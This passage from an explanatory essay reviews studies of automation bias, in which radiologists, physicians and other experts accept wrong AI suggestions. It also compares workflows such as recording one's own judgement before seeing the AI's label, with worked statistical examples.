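|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced radiologists, but was surprised that they also impaired the most experienced.

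These figures compare results with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't directly measure how well each group would have done alone. A simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose each radiologist copied the suggestion in some cases and graded the rest as she would have done without it. The share she copied then equals the difference in the last column. The inexperienced group would have copied 60 per cent of the suggestions and graded the other 40 per cent alone. Since they were right on 20 per cent of the wrongly labelled mammograms, they would have been right about half the time on their own. By the same reasoning, the very experienced group would have copied 37 per cent and been right 72 per cent of the time on their own.

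On this model, experience protected the radiologists because the most experienced were better at grading and copied less. The inexperienced had good reason to copy, since they got about 62 per cent of the 40 test cases right with the suggestions and would have got about 49 per cent right alone. The very experienced would have done about equally well with or without them. These conclusions assume that the wrongly labelled mammograms were no harder than the rest. With only 27 radiologists in three groups, a few unusually trusting or sceptical people could have changed a group's average considerably.

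The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which may also have affected the results. A radiologist who agreed with all ten, and knew nothing else about the system, could reasonably expect about 92 per cent of later suggestions to be correct (11 out of 12, by a standard rule for estimating a rate from a short record), but only 70 per cent were. An expert who spots some of the errors can lower her expectations, while a novice who accepts them has no sign that the system has become less reliable. Software in routine use seldom gets worse so quickly, so the design may have favoured the experienced group more than everyday work would.

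Sánchez points out that the AI's error rate was far higher than in systems in clinical use, and that the readings did not affect patients. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. It could be smaller, because radiologists take more care when a patient's health depends on the answer, or larger, because errors are rarer.

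Evidence from practice suggests that doctors often catch a machine's errors. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the mistaken diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in a tenth of cases patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. Those clinicians overruled wrong labels much more often than the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did, but choosing among several BI-RADS categories is a different task from confirming a heart rhythm.

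### Specialists doing their own kind of work

Experiments with lay participants may exaggerate automation bias, because people with nothing at stake have little reason to check. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed experiments on AI systems that explain their output. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks like those in their own jobs.

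Five of the studies that found the bias recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them problems such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested people with relevant training, such as medical students, on tasks that were not part of their work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The remaining three tested specialists on realistic tasks, and Ziadeh and Knoche describe the evidence for the bias in these three as much weaker.

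That breakdown adds up to ten studies, and one study appears twice in the list of nine. Ziadeh and Knoche also counted studies without accounting for their size. Experiments with specialists are often small, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested the experts the system was meant for.

The pattern may also have more to do with motivation than with expertise. Crowd workers want to finish quickly, and Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that a lack of incentive to review the AI's advice explains much of the bias. That supports the effort view, but it is only weak evidence on whether knowledge of the subject helps. Most of the studies that found the bias also asked for predictions, which tend to be harder than diagnoses. Face matching would allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers could give passport officers and members of the public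 the same pairs, labels and rewards.

The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were doing the kind of work they normally do, and even the most experienced did far worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong. A realistic task is evidently not enough to prevent the bias.

### When the label comes with an argument

An expert can check a one-word label only against the evidence. A language model can add a page of reasons, and an expert should be good at finding the flaw in a bad argument. But a fluent argument might also persuade her, or she might read only the conclusion and treat it as a label.

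Several recent trials have given doctors such advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Qazi and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

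| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis in first place | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, physicians offered altered advice in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower on reasoning than the comparison group (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from those three cases, they scored about 28 points lower on them. Physicians in both groups chose whether to look at the advice, and about 70 per cent in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because the comparison group was offered unaltered advice, the 28 points include the help that the other physicians missed as well as any harm from the errors.

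Fluent text doesn't always persuade doctors. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians who had access to it. The researchers proposed one possible explanation, that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test it.

To test whether the argument matters, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied it in the experiment that LMU München's press release describes, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The 101 radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and each diagnosed 20 published cases. The advice came from GPT-4, and the researchers left its mistakes in. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis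 was right.

| Format | Average length | Model's diagnosis right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 63 words | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 209 words | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors. It did so compared with the list, but radiologists gave the model's wrong answer about as often with the reasoning as with the single diagnosis. The reasoning's advantage over the single diagnosis came from cases where the model was right. Radiologists accepted correct diagnoses at least as readily when they saw the reasoning, and the model produced slightly more of them in that format.

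The quality of the explanation seems to have made little difference. When shown step-by-step explanations, radiologists gave the right diagnosis 91 per cent of the time when the explanation was right and 94 per cent when it was wrong. They may have treated the explanation much like a short label, looking at the conclusion and ignoring the steps. Or they may have reached the same diagnosis themselves and seen no need to object to it.

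Each format produced only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so one unusual case could have changed these percentages greatly. Some radiologists who gave the model's wrong answer may have reached it on their own. The single diagnosis also often came with a brief explanation, so it was more than a label.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels of experience, each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They first gave a diagnosis from the admission record alone, then saw ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally read its reasoning. They could revise their answer after each step. Their scores improved after they saw the list but did not improve significantly further after they read the reasoning, so here too most of the improvement seems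 to have come from seeing the AI's conclusions.

When the right disease was missing from the list, the physicians were much less likely to improve their answers, and reading the reasoning did not change this. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model misled them, but the analysis groups unchanged answers with ones that got worse. A physician who sees ten wrong diagnoses has no correct one to adopt, so she may fail to improve without being misled. The estimated odds ratio of 46 is also extremely uncertain, with an interval from 6 to 5,868.

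### Skill, years and knowledge of the machine

The word "expertise" can mean skill at the task, years in the job or knowledge of how the AI fails. These often go together, but a radiologist with 20 years' experience may have only average skill, and a newly qualified one may know more about the software's weaknesses than her supervisors. Ziadeh and Knoche draw a similar distinction between knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI. They add that most studies rely on participants' ratings of their own knowledge, which may be wrong.

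Expertise should protect against misleading labels because experts have stronger evidence of their own, and several studies are consistent with this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. Less skilled doctors also gain more from advice in general. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, the share of correct treatment decisions rose from 67 to 83 per cent among junior specialists and from 60 to 85 per cent among non-specialists, while expert specialists did not improve significantly. Yu and colleagues found the same difference between blood specialists and other doctors.

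However, a small gain doesn't prove that a specialist gives advice less weight, because someone who is usually right has little room to improve. Not all studies find a clear division by expertise, either. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant difference in benefit between intermediate and senior doctors, but with 42 participants it could easily have missed one. A direct test would measure each expert's accuracy without labels, then check whether that accuracy predicts how well she resists wrong labels on other cases.

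Skill may also offer little protection on cases that are hard for both people and machines, which is where experts need it most. An officer with a d′ of 3 on ordinary pairs might have a d′ of only 1.1 on two strangers who look almost identical. She would then be no better protected on those pairs than the least skilled judge in the first table.

Experience is easier to measure than skill, but the evidence that it protects against misleading labels is mixed. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, and the pathologists with more years of experience relied slightly less on the AI. In the eye-tracking study of chest X-rays, AI changed the order in which novices searched but had no significant effect on experts. Yet Taib and colleagues' readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, still missed many more cancers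 when the AI didn't mark them. Experience may help more when the AI misjudges a visible finding than when it fails to mark one, because radiologists can't judge a cancer they haven't noticed. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the formats had broadly similar effects on radiologists with more and less than 12 years in the field, though that comparison covers all the cases, not only those the model got wrong.

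People who use a machine for years learn what errors it makes only if they find out when it was wrong. Suppose that eight in 1,000 women screened have cancer and the software misses one cancer in ten. The software would then miss a cancer in about one of every 1,250 mammograms a radiologist reads. If the radiologist missed it too, she might not find out until the patient developed symptoms, long after she had forgotten the image.

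Professionals outside medicine face similar difficulties. The fingerprint examiners who favoured whichever print topped a shuffled list were working experts, so their training did not fully protect them. Only a comparison with novices on the same task could show whether it helped at all.

Judges who see risk scores learn about only some of the scores' errors. If a judge releases a defendant because of a score that is too low, a new arrest may reveal the mistake. But if she detains someone because of a score that is too high, she never learns that he would have stayed out of trouble. Over a long career, she could therefore learn to doubt low scores while still trusting high ones. Experiments in which crowd workers predict reoffending can't show how strong this effect is, because the participants have neither a judge's experience nor her responsibility.

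Knowing specifically how an AI fails might protect even someone with little skill. A general warning that language models make mistakes doesn't help a doctor identify which recommendation to doubt. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all been trained to evaluate language model output critically, yet errors in that output still lowered their scores. Sánchez notes, however, that the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without preventing it. Being suspicious only of AI may not help much either. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

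Explanations of a model's predictions could in principle show an expert what went wrong in a particular case. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers a study by Jabbour and colleagues that tested this with a systematically biased model. The model's predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent. When clinicians also saw explanations, their accuracy was 63.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

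Warning physicians directly about the individual case has had better results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a reliability rating averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong recommendations, it averaged about 15 points on each.

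Of these randomised trials, only this one shows a benefit from telling experts more about the machine's reliability. The researchers tested the overall accuracy figure and the case-by-case traffic-light rating together. The physicians may not have become better at finding errors themselves, because the traffic light is also a label. A doctor could follow a green light as uncritically as the recommendation beside it, and the light would stay green if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

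## Does judging first, before seeing the label, keep the assessment independent?

An expert who is shown a reliability rating beside an AI's recommendation still sees the recommendation before she judges the case. An institution could instead ask her to judge the case first. Her first assessment would then be independent, but her final one might not be, because she could change her mind after seeing the recommendation.

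### Four ways to arrange the work

An expert and a machine can share a case in at least four ways.

1. The software shows its label from the start, and the expert gives one answer. Radiologists call this concurrent display.
2. The expert records her own answer. The software then shows its label, and she keeps or changes her answer. Radiologists call this second-reader display.
3. The expert gives a final answer without ever seeing the label. A formula combines her answer with the machine's, or another person decides when the two disagree.
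4. The expert starts with the evidence alone, and the label appears only if she asks for it.

The information view best supports showing the label from the start, because the expert can then use the label to guide her search. The other three views give reasons to delay or hide it.

On the attention view, recording an answer first should help because the expert searches the whole image before a mark can draw her eyes to one part of it. On the effort view, it should also help because she has no answer to accept while she works, though she may work less carefully if she knows one is coming. On the decision view, it may help less, because the label can still change how much evidence she wants when she reconsiders. On the information view, the order shouldn't matter if she weighs the image and the label correctly.

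Keeping the two judgements separate should help most if the decision view is right, because a label can't shift the threshold of an expert who never sees it. It also keeps the label from distracting her or letting her do less work. If the information view is right, separation should help only when the formula or the other person weighs the two judgements better than she would have.

Showing the label only on request should help on the attention view if the expert studies the evidence before she asks. The effort view predicts little protection, because clicking a button is easier than working through a hard case. On the decision view, the label affects her as soon as she sees it. The information view predicts that she will ask when she is unsure, which is a good use of the label but leaves her confident mistakes uncorrected.

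An expert can sometimes infer the AI's recommendation even when the label is hidden. For example, if only travellers the machine has given a green sign reach an officer, she knows its recommendation before she assesses them. To judge independently, she would also have to see some travellers the machine had rejected, without knowing which ones they were.

### What an independent judgement adds

Suppose an officer compares faces with a d′ of 1.4 and a machine does so with a d′ of 2.0. Each rates how alike two faces are, and a formula adds the ratings with the best possible weights. If their errors are unrelated, the combined judgement has

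d′ = √(1.4² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.44

If half of the pairs match and both kinds of error are equally bad, the officer alone is right 76 per cent of the time, the machine 84 per cent and the combination 89 per cent.

Their errors may instead be correlated, so that when the machine overrates the resemblance between two faces, the officer tends to overrate it too. If the correlation is ρ, the best combination has

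d′ = √[(1.4² + 2.0² − 2ρ × 1.4 × 2.0) ÷ (1 − ρ²)]

Most of the officer's contribution disappears at a correlation of 0.5, where d′ is about 2.05, or 85 per cent correct, and all of it disappears at 0.7.

This correlation reflects shared mistakes from any cause, not only those caused by the label. If hiding the label lowered the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3, the combined d′ would rise to about 2.17, and accuracy would increase by little more than one percentage point.

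The weights matter too. With a correlation of 0.5, the machine's rating should count about three times as much as the officer's, and a plain average would have a d′ of 1.96, slightly worse than the machine alone. Even with unrelated errors, giving the officer's rating nine-tenths of the weight would reduce the combined d′ to 1.61. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), which models several rules for using AI advice, therefore goes too far in claiming that any weighted combination of two independent judgements is on average more accurate than either.

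### Radiologists who kept their first answer

The most direct test with experts comes from *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. AI software showed its confidence in each finding and put a red triangle beside any that reached 60 per cent. Eleven radiologists saw this from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

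| | Label from the start | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right, clearer findings | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, clearer findings | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

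The "clearer findings" are those on which Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to disagree least. The differences are in the direction that all four views predict for a more influential label, but most are small. The study had too few radiologists to reliably detect small differences in accuracy.

The red triangle itself had a clearer effect. Radiologists who saw the labels from the start reported 20 per cent of the findings that fell just short of the 60 per cent cut-off and 48 per cent of those just above it. For radiologists who judged first, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. Most of this 15-point increase must come from the findings themselves, because these radiologists recorded nearly all of their answers before seeing any triangles. The triangle therefore seems to account for about 13 points of the other group's 28-point increase.

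Those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and 65 of the changes were towards the AI. They moved towards the AI's answer in about 5 per cent of the cases where they had disagreed with it. Judging first kept their assessments independent, but the AI then contributed almost nothing to them.

Pride may be one reason. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that going back over a finished diagnosis takes effort, and these radiologists often spent little time on the AI's output. But they had good reason to ignore many of the flags, since a panel of 10 to 13 experts judged only 52 per cent of the flagged findings to be present. They had less reason to keep findings that the AI had not flagged, because they reported findings that were not there more often than the AI did (9 per cent, compared with 6).

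Seeing the label early may also have a benefit, because an early disagreement with the AI may prompt useful doubt. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 11 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who had judged first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent. These differences are uncertain because the radiologists varied widely in how often they asked.

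Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the label from the start but requiring written reasons when a radiologist strongly disagrees with the AI on a critical finding. This might prompt a closer look, but it would also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, radiologists followed a wrong label more often when the file would show their disagreement.

### Judges who gave up their first answer

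Other people have changed their minds much more readily. *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure* (2023), an honours thesis from the University of Adelaide, reports an experiment in which 74 lay participants judged pairs of faces, saw the verdict of a system that was 95 per cent accurate, and then answered again. When the verdict was wrong, 64.5 per cent of their final answers were right, compared with 68.2 per cent for a group from an earlier study who saw the verdict from the start. The system made only four errors, so this difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that judging first protected participants from the system's errors.

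On the wrongly labelled pairs, about 78 per cent of first answers were right, but participants abandoned nearly a fifth of those after seeing the label. On the correctly labelled pairs, they switched from wrong to right on about 10 per cent of trials and almost never from right to wrong. Overall, seeing the label raised their accuracy by about 8 points.

Even confident people changed their assessments. In the thesis's second experiment, 56 psychology students also rated how sure they were of their answers. When the system's verdict was wrong, students who had answered "definitely" moved towards it 43 per cent of the time, by becoming less sure or switching answers.

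Experts can also abandon their first judgement after seeing the label. In Pesapane and colleagues' mammography experiment, radiologists who judged first gave up correct assessments nearly as often as they followed an altered recommendation shown before they decided. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists also gave their estimates first, but two weeks before seeing the AI's, so we can learn little from their results about whether experts keep a judgement they recorded moments before seeing the label.

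The system's accuracy may explain some of the difference from the veterinary radiologists, because a verdict that is right 95 per cent of the time is a much better reason to change an answer than a flag that is right half the time.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared judging first with other ways to make people think. Its 199 lay participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to choose first and could then revise, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

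| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Choose first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Identified the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The three obstacles together reduced reliance on wrong suggestions without lowering overall accuracy, but participants still did far worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people with no AI. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three, so a wait that required no recorded answer may have worked about as well as choosing first. This fits the effort view, because it suggests that the benefit came from time to think rather than from commitment to an answer.

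Despite the benefit, participants rated the systems with obstacles as more complex, and people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. The veterinary radiologists also disliked judging first. Those who judged first rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 among those who saw its output from the start, although both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

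The obstacles may also help some people more than others. On meals where the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy demanding thought improved from 2 to 11 per cent on a stricter measure that also required the best replacement ingredient. The rest improved from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

### Extra reading time

Hospitals have a practical reason to prefer concurrent display if a second look takes longer. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that in several studies radiologists read faster with concurrent display and performed only minimally worse, but that the data are limited and the results vary.

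A newer review, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), combined studies of radiologists who searched CT scans for lung nodules, but it doesn't settle the question. Compared with unaided reading, second-reader display added an average of 78 seconds per scan in three studies, and concurrent display saved an average of 11 seconds in two. Neither difference was statistically significant. The uncertainty range for concurrent display runs from about eight minutes saved to eight minutes lost, so that estimate is too imprecise to be useful.

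Radiologists found more nodules with software, both when they read the scan before seeing its marks (second-reader) and when they saw the marks from the start (concurrent). Sensitivity rose from 21-74 per cent to 38-86 per cent in the second-reader studies, and from 64-72 per cent to 80-84 per cent in the concurrent ones. Most of these studies used different scans and readers, so the ranges can't show which arrangement is better. The figures also combine all nodules, but testing independence would require looking separately at the nodules the software missed.

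Experts can save time by starting from a human colleague's marks. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, four radiologists in a British screening trial read some CT scans alone and started others from nodules that a radiographer had marked. With the marks, the average reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes and sensitivity rose from 78 to 91 per cent, but false alarms also rose, from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. A hospital that hid the marks until the radiologist had finished would lose much of the time saved.

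### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists have a related problem, in that seeing a suspect's clear fingerprint may lead an examiner to find the same features in a smudged print from the crime scene. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, and colleagues developed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking to prevent this. The examiner first studies the smudged print alone and documents the features she can make out. She then looks at the suspect's print, or the list of candidates that software has found in a database, and compares the prints. If she later revises her description of the smudged print, she records the change, so anyone can see which features she found before she saw the other prints.

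*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* summarises evidence that outside information can change what examiners conclude. In a 2006 experiment by Dror and Charlton, fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The effect was stronger for difficult prints. The experiment shows why the order in which examiners receive information might matter, but it did not test whether revealing evidence in stages prevents this effect.

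In this procedure, the examiner first records only a description of the evidence, not a verdict, so she has no conclusion to defend when she sees the candidates. A radiologist could similarly mark every suspicious spot on a mammogram before seeing the software's marks.

Even a shuffled list without scores would not make the examiner's comparison fully independent of the software. The examiner knows that the software picked every candidate for its resemblance to the unknown print or face, and this selection makes the list likely to include innocent people who are unusually hard to rule out.

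### Combining answers that stay separate

An expert who never sees the label can't defer to it or stubbornly resist it. *Beyond AI advice* tests such an arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. The researchers simulated it using more than 41,000 existing judgements on ten tasks, including skin cancer, colonoscopy, faked videos and predictions of rearrest. Some of the judges were medical specialists, but many were lay participants.

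The arrangement raised the share of correct answers by 4.45 percentage points compared with showing people the AI's advice. The gain came from cases where the AI was right. People who had disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, while an independent second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of such disagreements.

When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did about 12 points worse than advice. People who had the right answer kept it 80 per cent of the time after seeing wrong advice, but the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time. Hiding the AI's answer doesn't prevent mistakes that people and the AI share.

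This is a serious drawback when the human's job is to catch the machine's errors. In the passport example, if a second, equally good officer had to confirm every objection, and the two officers' errors were unrelated, they would stop only 64 per cent of the impostors with a green sign, instead of 80 per cent. The airport could instead question every traveller whom either the machine or the officer rejects. That would keep the figure at 80 per cent but delay honest travellers more often.

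In the simulation, the AI and the first judge disagreed, and so needed a second judge, in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. An organisation could save its best experts for these disagreements. When the first judge was among the least accurate third, accuracy was 17 points higher than with AI advice if the second judge came from the most accurate third, but about a point lower if the second judge also came from the least accurate third.

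With a very accurate machine, any fixed role for people may lower the result. If all errors are unrelated and both people have the same accuracy *h*, a second person who settles disagreements improves on a machine with accuracy *m* only when

(*h* ÷ (1 − *h*))² > *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

People who are right 75 per cent of the time have odds of 3 to 1 of being right. Squaring those odds gives 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, so they can improve only on a machine that is less than 90 per cent accurate. With a 98 per cent accurate machine, the arrangement would be right about 93 per cent of the time, which is worse than the machine alone but better than the 83 per cent that Carragher and Hancock's participants achieved when they saw labels from an equally accurate system.

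A formula with the best weights avoids this loss because it can give a person's answer almost no weight. But the best weights depend on how often the person and the software make the same mistakes, which an organisation can learn only from cases where it knows the correct answer. The best weights may also change when the software changes.

### Careless first judgements

An officer who knows the label is coming has less reason to study the faces before it appears. She could press "same" for everyone and reconsider only when the label turns red. Judging first would then be the same as seeing the label at the start, except for one extra click.

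The veterinary study can't show whether expecting an AI label made radiologists hurry their first reading. Every finding defaulted to "absent" unless a radiologist changed it, so a hurried reading would have looked much like a careful reading of a healthy dog. The study also had no comparison group that worked without AI. A proper test would compare the first answers of people who expect a label with the answers of people who know they will never get one.

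*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a protocol that makes a careless answer harder to give. Accountants must record their conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence from 0 to 100 per cent before they can see a language model's output. The paper calls it an open question whether this reduces harmful reliance on the model or entrenches a wrong first judgement.

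An employer could also withhold the label in a random share of cases, so that the officer's first answer is sometimes final. If the employer planted some impostors whom the machine was known to accept, it could count from the recorded answers how many she catches before seeing the label, which would show whether she is looking carefully, and how many of those she lets through after seeing the green sign, which would show how far the sign sways her.
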